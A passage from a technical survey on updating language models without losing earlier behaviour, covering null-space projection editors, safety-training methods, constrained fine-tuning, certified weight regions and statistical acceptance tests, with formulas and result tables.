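$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

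where K_p holds the keys of facts that the developer edited earlier. The solution is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

This formula inserts P into the standard formula for a sequence of edits and replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with the identity matrix I. Fang and colleagues describe the change as a single line of code.

The objective still contains two penalties. The term ‖ΔP‖² keeps the update small, while ‖ΔPK_p‖² discourages changes to earlier edits but doesn't prevent them, so these changes accumulate over long sequences of edits. *EvoEdit* therefore updates the projector after each edit so that it covers the earlier ones too.

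The two-weight model shows the effect of the first penalty. Suppose the reference inputs are (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), and the output on a new input (1, 1) should rise from 2 to 3. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 2 and 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 leaves only the second weight free to change. Raising that weight by 1 would raise the output to 3 and change each reference output by only 0.05. But AlphaEdit's formula raises it by only 0.5, so the output reaches 2.5.

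For a single new fact with key k, the formula closes a share s/(1+s) of the gap, where s = kᵀPk is the squared length of the part of k that lies in the free directions. The edit closes 90% of the gap if s is 9 and does nothing if s is 0. A projection therefore doesn't fully remove the conflict between adding a new fact and preserving old outputs, but it works well when the new fact's key differs enough from the keys already in use.

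### AlphaEdit's results

Fang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights), GPT-J (6 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They made 2,000 edits to each model, 100 at a time, using two standard datasets. The table gives results for two of the models on one of these datasets, Counterfact, which consists of false statements for the model to learn. MEMIT is the standard editor with a preservation penalty, and RECT adds limits on the weight updates. An edit succeeds if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often the model still favours the correct answer for related subjects that were not edited.

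| Model and editor | Edit success (%) | Success on paraphrases (%) | Related facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| RECT | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit beats MEMIT in edit success by 33 points on Llama 3 but by only about 1 point on GPT-J, so a penalty doesn't always interfere with adding new facts. Its advantage on related facts is more consistent, at 6 to 16 points across the three models.

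Still, the share of related facts that Llama 3 kept fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, even though AlphaEdit has a proof that old outputs don't change. The proof covers only keys built from the protected directions. A related subject's key probably resembles the edited subject's key, including in the free directions where the edit acts. Results on the other dataset, ZsRE, fit this explanation. Its check uses unrelated questions, on which Llama 3 scored 31.9% before AlphaEdit's edits and 32.6% after, while MEMIT lowered the score to 18.5%.

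AlphaEdit also preserved Llama 3's general language skills. On six tasks, including sentiment classification and broad knowledge questions, the model stayed at its original level even after 3,000 edits, while its scores with the other editors were approaching zero by 2,000. Adding the projection to MEMIT, RECT and a third editor, PRUNE, improved their editing scores by an average of 28% and their general scores by 43%, which is the clearest evidence that the projection itself is responsible for the gains.

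Fluent text isn't proof of intact knowledge, though. One edit taught GPT2-XL that Lower Assam, a region of India, is in Romania. After MEMIT's edits, the model answered a question about getting there with a string of seas and fragments of words. After AlphaEdit's, it wrote readable travel advice that named Bari, an Italian city, as Romania's capital. (A model as weak as GPT2-XL might have made that mistake anyway.)

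Fang and colleagues presented this work in 2025, and even their largest model is small by current standards. They left reasoning models untested.

### Null-space projection in safety training

Safety training has the same problem as fact editing, because teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at maths or at following instructions, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses AlphaEdit's projector to reduce this loss. Its method, NSPO, treats general ability as the behaviour to preserve and safety as the new task.

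NSPO builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, a separate safety model scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. GRPO normally adds a KL penalty, but Niu and colleagues object that this works against the training by pulling the model back towards its less safe starting point. They drop the penalty and multiply each layer's gradient by a projector built from 1,000 examples of common-sense, maths and programming tasks, with an eigenvalue threshold of 0.0005.

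The table shows results on Qwen2.5-7B, including those for two other safety methods. BFPO trains on data about both helpfulness and safety, while W-DOOR trains the model to refuse and to unlearn harmful answers. The first two rows show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The other rows show scores on general tasks.

| Benchmark | Before | NSPO | BFPO | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
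| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 13.8 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 41.9 | 19.5 | 34.3 | 15.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 57.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 74.8 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 37.2 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 76.0 |

BFPO kept the model's skills but improved safety much less, and W-DOOR made the model safe but greatly weakened its maths. NSPO avoided both problems. On Llama3-8B, it cut the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded from 7.5% to 0.2%. The AlpacaEval score fell by about 3 points, while the other six general scores stayed within a point of the original. None of the 14 benchmarks directly measures refusals of harmless requests, a common failure of safety training.

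Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with GRPO, with and without the KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but damaged their general skills. Adding the penalty preserved those skills but made the models much less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and general skills. This directly supports preferring a projection to a penalty, but the comparison reports only one version of GRPO with a penalty. Niu and colleagues give the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it's hard to tell how a well-tuned penalty would have done. NSPO was also faster than GRPO with the penalty. A training step for Llama took 85 seconds with NSPO, 108 with the KL penalty and 81 with neither.

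The choice of reference examples mattered little. With a projector built only from programming examples, Qwen scored 83.2% on school maths, compared with 82.9% for a projector built only from maths examples. Varying the threshold from 0.0005 to 0.05 changed the maths score by at most about one point. Supporters can take these results as a sign that protection extends well beyond the reference examples, as the argument about weighted sums would lead them to expect. The results could also mean that these benchmarks are too coarse to show the differences.

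The first of NSPO's two mathematical guarantees is that general ability survives, because a projected step leaves the layer's outputs on the reference inputs unchanged. As with AlphaEdit, this would hold for a step of any size if the eigenvalues were exactly zero, but the threshold makes it approximate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step separately, which can push the update back into protected directions unless the developer projects after the rescaling.

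The second guarantee is that safety training still makes progress, and this one is only first-order, meaning that it relies on the slope of the loss at the current weights. If G is the safety gradient for one layer, its inner product with the projected gradient is

$$\langle G, GP\rangle = \|G\hat U\|^2 \ge 0$$

A small enough projected step therefore can't increase the safety loss to first order. This guarantee doesn't cover larger steps or ensure that the progress is useful. If refusals depended entirely on protected directions, the projected gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The method works only if safety has at least some directions of its own, an assumption other researchers dispute.

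Developers can use the same projector without changing any weights. *DNAlign* (2026) computes one from neutral prompts and applies it to control signals that steer the model's internal state away from harmful outputs.

### Removing conflicts between gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, also project safety gradients, but they protect the loss on reference tasks instead of each layer's outputs. Their method is called OGPSA. They use two reference sets, with 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For each set i, they compute the gradient gᵢ of the model's average loss. A small weight change Δθ then alters that loss by about

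$$L_i(\theta+\Delta\theta) - L_i(\theta) \approx \langle g_i, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

To first order, the loss stays the same if Δθ is perpendicular to gᵢ. OGPSA turns the reference gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, makes these the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along them:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - U(U^\top g_{\text{safe}})$$

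Suppose the safety gradient is (2, 1) and the only reference gradient is (−1, 1). An ordinary step of size 0.1 lowers the safety loss by about 0.5 but raises the reference loss by 0.1. The projected gradient is (1.5, 1.5). Following it with the same step size lowers the safety loss by 0.45, or 90% of the ordinary step's reduction, and leaves the reference loss unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that, among directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order, the projected one lowers the safety loss fastest.

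OGPSA restricts training far less than NSPO does. With two reference sets, it removes at most two directions from a space with billions of dimensions. But it protects only the average loss on each set, so the model can get worse on some reference examples if it gets better on others. OGPSA also removes the overlap between the safety and reference gradients even when the safety step would help the reference task. A-GEM, the gradient projection that held harmful compliance below 2% in the earlier comparison by Alssum and colleagues, projects only when the gradients conflict.

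Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of safety training on Qwen2.5-7B: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | StrongReject (resisting jailbreaks) | WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | IFEval (following instructions) |
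|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 64.2 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 3.6 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 41.4 | 1.6 | 63.2 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 72.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 63.4 |

With DPO, the projection improved all four scores. With SFT, it recovered most of the lost skills but reduced safety by 3 and 7 points, so the trade-off between skills and safety was milder but remained. GPM, an older projection method that protects directions in each layer's activations, restored the SimpleQA score only to 1.1% after SFT.

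The headline result is less impressive than it looks because most of the gain comes from one benchmark, SimpleQA. When SFT and DPO are run in sequence, OGPSA raises the "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama3.1-8B. This figure averages the percentage change on ten benchmarks, so a test with a tiny starting score can dominate it. When the average is recalculated from the individual scores, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained on Qwen and for more than the whole gain on Llama. Yet OGPSA raised Qwen's accuracy on that test only from 0.5% to 3.0%. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores, and they report no error bars.

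Their experiments also show how quickly the protection weakens without updates. The reference gradients describe the loss only near the weights where they were computed and ignore its curvature, so they become less accurate as training changes the weights. Sun and colleagues recompute them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT. When they computed them only once, the SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.5%, no better than without the projection. After SFT it was 1.0%, compared with 3.6% with regular updates. Recomputing makes training longer. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes alone and 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, though mixing in 10,000 general examples instead took over 4 hours.

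The experiments gave mixed evidence on whether reference data must match the skill it is meant to protect. In the DPO experiments, protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.9%, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2%, which suggests that developers need a reference set for each skill they care about. But in an SFT experiment, 200 school maths problems were enough to bring the score back to 3.4%, even though SimpleQA is unrelated to maths.

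Sun and colleagues say that their result is local, applies only to the chosen reference losses, and doesn't guarantee that other abilities will survive. They also warn that a model that stays useful after safety training can seem safer than it is. They recommend combining the projection with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), evaluation and human oversight.

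## The case for hard limits and certified regions

With a penalty or a projection, the developer picks a strength or a threshold and finds out afterwards how much the old behaviour changed. Supporters of hard limits want the developer to state the acceptable damage first. Constrained fine-tuning applies the general constrained problem described earlier to a safety loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)\le\tau$$

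L_safe is the average loss on a reference set of harmful requests paired with safe answers, and τ is the highest value the developer will accept. While L_safe is below τ, the developer can concentrate training on the task.

### Letting the penalty weight adjust itself

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give three reasons to prefer a stated limit to a fixed penalty. The most practical is that penalties are hard to tune, since nobody knows in advance which penalty strength will produce the required level. In one example, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, finding a strength that came close enough to the target took seven full training runs.

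Some solutions also cannot be reached at any penalty strength. Suppose the task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30°, where cos x is about 0.87. With a penalty of strength c, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. No value of c gives 30°, because the minimum is at 90° for c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0° for c above 1, where cos x is 1.

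Their last reason is accountability. Weakening a penalty looks like routine tuning, but anyone reviewing the project can see when a developer raises the permitted rate of unsafe answers.

The multiplier method keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight λ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(L_{\text{safe}} - \tau)\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the safety loss is above the limit and falls while it is below. With a limit of 0.5 and a step size η of 0.1, a safety loss of 0.6 raises λ by 0.01, and a loss of 0.45 lowers it by 0.005. In the two-weight model, where the penalty needed a strength of 8 to pass the test, a λ that started at zero would rise until it reached 8, so the developer wouldn't have to search for that value.

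*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the multiplier rose while a language model's harmfulness score was above the limit and fell once the score dropped below it. This took only 20 training steps, starting from a model already trained with a fixed weight. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, as expected.

The multiplier adjusts only after a violation, so it can overshoot. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer only with a damped version of the update. They also concede that a model can break a limit on new data even if it satisfied that limit on its training data.

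### Correcting only the updates that break the limit

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, do without a multiplier. Each round starts with an ordinary training step on the task, which gives weights θ⁺. If the safety loss at θ⁺ is within the limit, the step stands. Otherwise the method moves the weights back towards safety:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^+ - \frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^+)-\tau}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

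Here g is the gradient of the safety loss at θ⁺. If the safety loss is 0.6, the limit is 0.5 and the squared norm of g is 4, the correction is (0.6 − 0.5)/4 = 0.025 times g. That lowers the safety loss by about 0.025 × 4 = 0.1, back to the limit. To first order, this is the smallest correction that meets the limit. A null-space projection, by contrast, restricts every update, including those that would do no damage.

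Chen and colleagues also cap the correction at the learning rate, 0.00005, which is 500 times smaller than the 0.025 in the example. With this cap, the safety loss would fall by only 0.0002 per round. In practice, the method probably often amounts to taking a small ordinary training step on safe data whenever the model is over the limit, so the model may need many rounds to get back under it. Removing the cap cut successful attacks from 9.5% to 5.0% but lowered maths accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

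The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on school maths with 10% harmful data added, averaged over four sources of harmful data. Lisa alternates between task data and safe data while a penalty limits how far the weights move. SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety.

| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
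| Before fine-tuning | 19.0 | 77.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| 3% random safe examples mixed in | 73.6 | 86.3 |
| Lisa | 19.1 | 78.5 |
| SafeGrad | 30.2 | 85.7 |
| SPARD | 9.5 | 85.8 |

SPARD kept nearly all the maths gain and left the model safer than it was at the start, while adding only 8.1% to the training time. Much of the safety came from the limit. When the researchers mixed the same kind of carefully selected safe examples into the training data without enforcing a limit, 74.9% of attacks succeeded.

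The limit's effectiveness also depends on the choice of safe examples. With the limit in place, 15.9% of attacks succeeded when the safe examples were random, and 58.8% succeeded when they were unlike the fine-tuning data. SPARD selects varied examples that resemble the fine-tuning data, which includes the attack. Its safe examples come from the same collections as the harmful ones, so these attacks are probably easier to defend against than one from an unfamiliar source.

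### Limiting the share of bad cases

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) points out that a limit on the average rise in loss can hide serious failures. Suppose an update leaves the loss unchanged on 90 of 100 safety examples and raises it by 1 on the other 10. On those 10, the probability of the safe answer falls to 37% of its old value. The average rise is only 0.1, so the update satisfies a limit of 0.1.

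A chance constraint limits how many examples get much worse:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\}\le\alpha$$

Δℓᵢ is the rise in loss on example i during fine-tuning, τ is now the largest acceptable rise, and α is the largest share of examples allowed to exceed τ. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the update above fails because 10% of the examples exceed τ.

Gradient descent can't use this count directly, because it jumps from 0 to 1. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp, max(0, 1 + β(Δℓᵢ − τ)), which is never smaller than the count. If the average of the ramps is at most α, the share of violations is too.

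But their main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05, and at these values the ramp simplifies to ten times the rise in loss, or zero if the loss fell. The constraint then limits the average rise, counting improvements as zero, to 0.005. This guarantees that at most 5% of the examples get worse by more than 0.1. But it is still a limit on an average, though a much stricter one in which improvements on some examples can't offset rises on others. The results may therefore be due as much to this strictness as to any special attention to the worst cases.

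The correction comes before the step. Let g be the average of the ramps minus α, so that a positive g means a violation. The update direction is

$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\kappa g-\nabla g^\top\nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

The constant κ controls how fast training may use up the remaining slack. Entesari and Fazlyab set it to one over the learning rate, which lets a plain gradient step use all the slack but no more. If the plain step already stays within this limit, λ is zero and the step is unchanged.

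They warn that this protection assumes exact values of g and its gradient, but training estimates both from small batches. Each of their batches contains ten safety examples, so one bad example is 10% of them, twice the permitted 5%. Sampling noise can therefore let violations through. Their remedy is to add a buffer by aiming for a stricter limit than the one that must hold.

The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, then task accuracy. SafeLoRA projects the finished adapter onto directions associated with safety.

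| Method | Sentiment | News topics | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0 / 94.0 | 35.0 / 89.0 | 35.0 / 17.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6 / 97.3 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 |
| SafeGrad | 44.5 / 96.7 | 45.0 / 88.8 | 49.5 / 54.2 |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3 / 95.2 | 35.8 / 89.8 | 35.8 / 13.5 |
| Chance constraint | 34.0 / 95.7 | 34.0 / 92.7 | 36.0 / 26.7 |

On the sentiment and news tasks, the constraint prevented the damage with almost no loss in task performance. On maths, it kept harm near the starting level but allowed only about a fifth of the gain from plain fine-tuning, and accuracy varied a lot between runs. The protection weakened only slightly as the attack grew. On the sentiment task, harmful replies rose from 31% to 34% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%.

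A limit measured relative to the old model also preserves that model's faults. Llama 3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 78.6% of the test requests before this fine-tuning and to between 77.6% and 79.4% after it. The limit may not preserve unusually good behaviour, however. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safer version of Qwen, its harm rate rose from 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8%. They suspect that the loss on the safety examples didn't capture all of the extra safety. They also hadn't retuned the tolerance for this model.

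The method roughly doubles the time per training step. A multiplier version of the same constraint avoids most of the added time and did about as well on sentiment. On maths, however, its harm rate was 38.0%, compared with 30.3% for the direct correction.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object that a chance constraint ignores how bad the permitted violations are. The ramp partly addresses this, because it grows with the size of the violation. Their method sets a limit for every example and gives each its own multiplier. In safety training, this means a minimum probability of refusal for every harmful request and a maximum for every harmless one, which also guards against over-refusal. Some limits may be impossible to meet, so the method lets examples exceed them, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. On three tasks with small language models,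 the method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance.

### Proving that a region of weights is safe

None of these methods proves that the finished model meets its limit. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a whole region of weights in which every model does, and then keep all updates inside it:

1. Define the property. The developer chooses a score and a limit δ on its average over some distribution of inputs. The experiments use the error rate on an earlier task, so δ = 0.1 means at least 90% accuracy.
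2. Find a large box. Every weight gets a lower and an upper bound. For each reference example, the method works out the worst output that any weights inside the box could produce. A multiplier method then widens the box while holding this worst-case score within the limit.
3. Project the update. Training can use any data and any algorithm. If a weight ends up outside its range, the developer moves it to the nearest bound.

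The worst-case calculation in step 2 passes ranges through the network. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer starts from that range. This covers every model in the box at once and takes at most four times as long as running the model normally.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be. In the two-weight model with a reference input of (1, 1), the output is w₁ + w₂ = 2 and may change by up to 0.1. The largest box with equal sides lets each weight vary from 0.95 to 1.05, so it excludes the weights (1.5, 0.5), even though they give the same output. A zonotope, roughly a box with slanted sides, could include them. The framework allows zonotopes, but the algorithms in the paper use boxes.

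The developer has only a sample of inputs, so the proof needs a correction for sampling error. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the condition

$$\hat\phi \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where φ̂ is the worst-case score on N examples and β is the accepted chance of a false certificate. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the correction is 0.039. To certify 90% accuracy, the worst case in the box must therefore reach 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough. The examples must be independent draws from the stated distribution, and the developer shouldn't have used them to choose the box.

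The certified models are tiny. For handwritten digits, the network has two convolutional layers with eight channels each and one dense layer, for a total of tens of thousands of weights at most. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method starts from a larger image network but updates and certifies only its final layers. For hate speech and sentiment, frozen commercial language models turn each text into a list of numbers, and the method certifies only a linear classifier with a few thousand weights that takes those numbers as input.

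Within these limits the method worked fairly well. It certified useful minimum accuracies on the old tasks, and its actual accuracy was often close to that of EWC. But a large box doesn't necessarily allow the changes a new task needs. In the hardest digit test, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. The best result without using examples of those digits in advance was 39%, and accuracy reached 73% when the search for the box could use them. A two-task run took 43 seconds, compared with 15 for EWC.

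Larger models pose a harder problem because the ranges widen with each layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of deep networks to end up effectively frozen.

One argument for certification is that it avoids re-testing. In a field such as medicine, an updated model may need a complete re-evaluation, which can be slow, expensive or impossible if the original data are no longer available. With a certified box, the developer only has to check that each weight is within its bounds, which requires no data. A company could even publish a model with its box and let customers fine-tune inside it.

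This argument holds for the certified property, but that property is narrow. A minimum average accuracy on hate speech doesn't guarantee accuracy for any one dialect, or any other behaviour. The proof also covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so it no longer applies if users start to write differently. It can't show that the model learned the new task either, because the definition has to hold for any new data. A developer would still have to test for all of these. A certified region reduces testing the most when many updates share one box and a single property matters far more than the rest.

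### Keeping the released file identical

A box can also protect the released file instead of the model's behaviour. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, work with compressed models that store each weight as one of 16 codes, multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Many different values round to the same code, and this range of values is the weight's cell. Their method, CellFill, trains only the position inside the cell:

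$$W = \hat W + M\odot\tanh(s\,BA^\top)$$

Ŵ holds the released weights, M holds the distance from each weight to the nearer edge of its cell, and s is a fixed number. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Training changes only the thin matrices A and B, as in LoRA. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no training step can push a weight out of its cell. For example, a released weight of 0.10 that is 0.01 from the edge stays between 0.09 and 0.11 and rounds back to its original code.

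The update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models with about 30 billion weights, and discarding it restores the original model. Numerical rounding can still break the guarantee. In each of two long series of updates, comparing the codes showed that one weight out of 1.4 billion had left its cell.

A separate LoRA adapter is just as easy to remove, but the cells also bound how far each weight can move. Confining an adapter to the cells reduced forgetting in all 16 runs that converged and had measurements from before and after.

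Liu and colleagues measured the downside of the limit by teaching Qwen3-1.7B 1,000 invented facts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case passages from LAMBADA, a collection unrelated to the training data. The second column gives the share of general text mixed in to reduce forgetting.

| Method | General text | Facts recalled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released 4-bit model | – | – | 28.7 |
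| All weights, no limit | 30% | 59.3% | 74.8 |
| All weights, inside cells | 30% | 58.9% | 71.0 |
| All weights, inside cells | 10% | 61.4% | 52.2 |
| CellFill, rank 64 | 10% | 66.7% | 42.3 |

With everything else equal, staying inside the cells lowered recall by about half a point. The comparison used only three pairs of runs, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.0. CellFill had the highest recall and the smallest rise in perplexity, though its lead in recall is within the variation between runs.

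Perplexity still rose by almost half with CellFill, even though every weight rounded back to its released code. In a series of six updates, the first alone lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by 8.2 points. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the released model's test results apply to the updated one. The developer can always go back to the version that passed those tests, but has to test the new version separately.

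## The case for testing the finished model and rejecting failures

CellFill's developers found its side effects by testing the updated model. Supporters of acceptance tests think this generalises, because a limit on weights, activations or gradients is a proxy for behaviour, and a developer with a finished model can measure the behaviour directly.

A test also works regardless of how the developer made the candidate. The acceptance test in Sunaryono's BRIDGE needs only the old model's predictions, the candidate's predictions and the correct answers, so in principle the same kind of test could judge a fully fine-tuned model, a LoRA adapter or an edited fact. It doesn't rely on a theory of which weights matter, so its result is still valid if EWC's diagonal approximation misjudges a weight or a projection uses the wrong eigenvalue threshold. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies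 for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compare this to drug approval, where regulators judge drugs mainly by their effects, even when nobody fully understands how they work.

Finally, when a candidate fails its test, users keep the model they already had, whereas a developer whose constraint fails may deploy a damaged model. This fallback is reassuring only if the old model is still good enough. If the update was meant to remove a dangerous behaviour, rejecting it leaves that behaviour in place.

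### Two errors and a margin

A developer can mistakenly adopt a candidate that is worse than the old model or reject one that is better. With a fixed number of test examples, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely.

The usual approach is to run both models on the same examples and look at the paired difference. Let g be the share of examples that only the candidate gets right, and l the share that only the old model gets right. The estimated gain is g − l, and with n examples its standard error is

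$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}$$

The developer adopts the candidate if a lower confidence bound on the gain is above a margin ε chosen in advance. For 95% confidence, the condition is

$$(g-l) - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > \varepsilon$$

In an earlier example, an update raised accuracy from 80% to 85% by correcting 13 answers in every 100 and getting 8 wrong that had been right. With 100 test examples, the standard error of the gain is 4.6 percentage points and its lower bound is −2.5 points. The candidate could easily be worse than the old model, so the developer keeps the old one. With 1,000 examples and the same percentages, the lower bound is 2.6 points, so the candidate passes if the required margin is below that.

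Testing both models on the same examples reduces the noise, because examples on which they agree contribute very little. If 6% of the candidate's answers had changed from wrong to right and 1% from right to wrong, the standard error of the difference on 1,000 examples would be 0.008. Testing each model on a separate set of 1,000 would roughly double it, to 0.017.

The margin can be positive or negative. A positive margin sets a minimum gain, which makes sense when replacing a model is expensive or risky. For old skills that the update wasn't meant to improve, a negative margin is suitable because it allows a small loss. The tolerances in Zhang and colleagues' slice-by-slice test are negative margins. Feng and colleagues combine the two approaches for medical classifiers, which they judge by sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients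 it clears). They accept an update if neither measure drops by more than the margin and at least one improves.

Caution has a price. Suppose a candidate really is 2 points better than the old model, and only one of the two is right on 21% of questions. With 1,000 examples and a margin of zero, the candidate passes only about 40% of the time. With 5,000 examples it passes about 93% of the time. (These figures concern average accuracy. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would hardly affect them.)

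### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Developers rarely train just one candidate. They try several learning rates, datasets or checkpoints and pick the one with the highest score. If Δ̂(c) is the measured gain of candidate c, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_c \hat\Delta(c)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_c\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Delta(c)\big]$$

The left side is the winner's average score, and the right side is the true gain of the best candidate. The highest score can't be lower than the truly best candidate's score, and sometimes another candidate scores higher by chance.

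Suppose ten candidates are all exactly as good as the old model, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. On average, the highest-scoring candidate will seem 2.2 points better than the old model. With 100 candidates, it will seem 3.6 points better. Real candidates are tested on the same examples, so their errors are partly shared and the overestimate is usually smaller.

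A confidence bound doesn't solve this by itself. Each of the ten candidates has a 5% chance of passing with a margin of zero, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The same thing can happen when a developer retrains after each rejection and tests again until something passes. This weakens the argument for testing, because retraining is the obvious answer to the complaint that a test can reject a bad update but can't fix it.

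The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one part of the data and evaluate it on another, but then both parts are small. Cross-fitting uses the data more efficiently. It splits the data into several folds and uses each fold in turn to evaluate a choice made on the others.

### BRIDGE

BRIDGE, which Sunaryono published in October 2026, combines cross-fitting with a lower bound and a margin. In the standard setup, it works as follows:

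1. Fit the underlying models on 630 labelled examples, and divide another 1,800 into three folds of 600.
2. Choose the best candidate on two folds and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat this until each fold has been the judge once.
3. Pool the results from the three judging folds and resample them 20,000 times, computing the gain each time. This procedure, called the bootstrap, estimates how much the gain would vary from one sample to another.
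4. Find the value that 95% of the resampled gains exceed. Accept the update if this value is above 0.005.
5. After an acceptance, choose the best candidate again using all 1,800 examples and deploy it. Otherwise, keep the current model.

The candidate deployed in step 5 can differ from those judged in step 2, so the value in step 4 isn't a true confidence bound on the deployed candidate's gain. Sunaryono therefore checked every deployed model on separate data. An update counts as a false improvement if it scores no better on that data than the model it replaced.

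The first setting had 11 datasets with 100 trials each. The score was weighted F1, which measures classification quality from 0 to 1. The table compares BRIDGE with the naive rule, which accepts any update that improves the validation score, and with three other rules that separate choosing an update from judging it. The last column is the number of accepted updates minus the number of false improvements.

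| Rule | Accepted | False improvements | Real improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,064 | 203 (19.1%) | 861 |
| Choose on two-thirds, judge on one-third | 153 | 2 (1.3%) | 151 |
| Choose on half, judge on half | 190 | 6 (3.2%) | 184 |
| Corrected t-test, choosing again in each split | 349 | 8 (2.3%) | 341 |
| BRIDGE | 284 | 3 (1.1%) | 281 |

BRIDGE avoided 200 false improvements but missed 580 real ones, about 380 of which were larger than the 0.005 margin and so not trivial. Updates BRIDGE accepted gained 0.0385 on average, compared with 0.0156 under the naive rule, but the naive rule accepted so many more that its total gain was about 50% higher. A developer who cares only about average performance, and loses nothing by replacing models, would therefore have done better with the naive rule. The case for BRIDGE depends on a bad update doing more harm than a missed good one.

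Rules other than BRIDGE also work. The two plain splits had similar shares of false improvements but found fewer real ones. The corrected t-test, which accounts for the overlap between repeated splits, found 60 more real improvements than BRIDGE and let through five more false ones. The difference between its false-improvement rate and BRIDGE's was not statistically significant.

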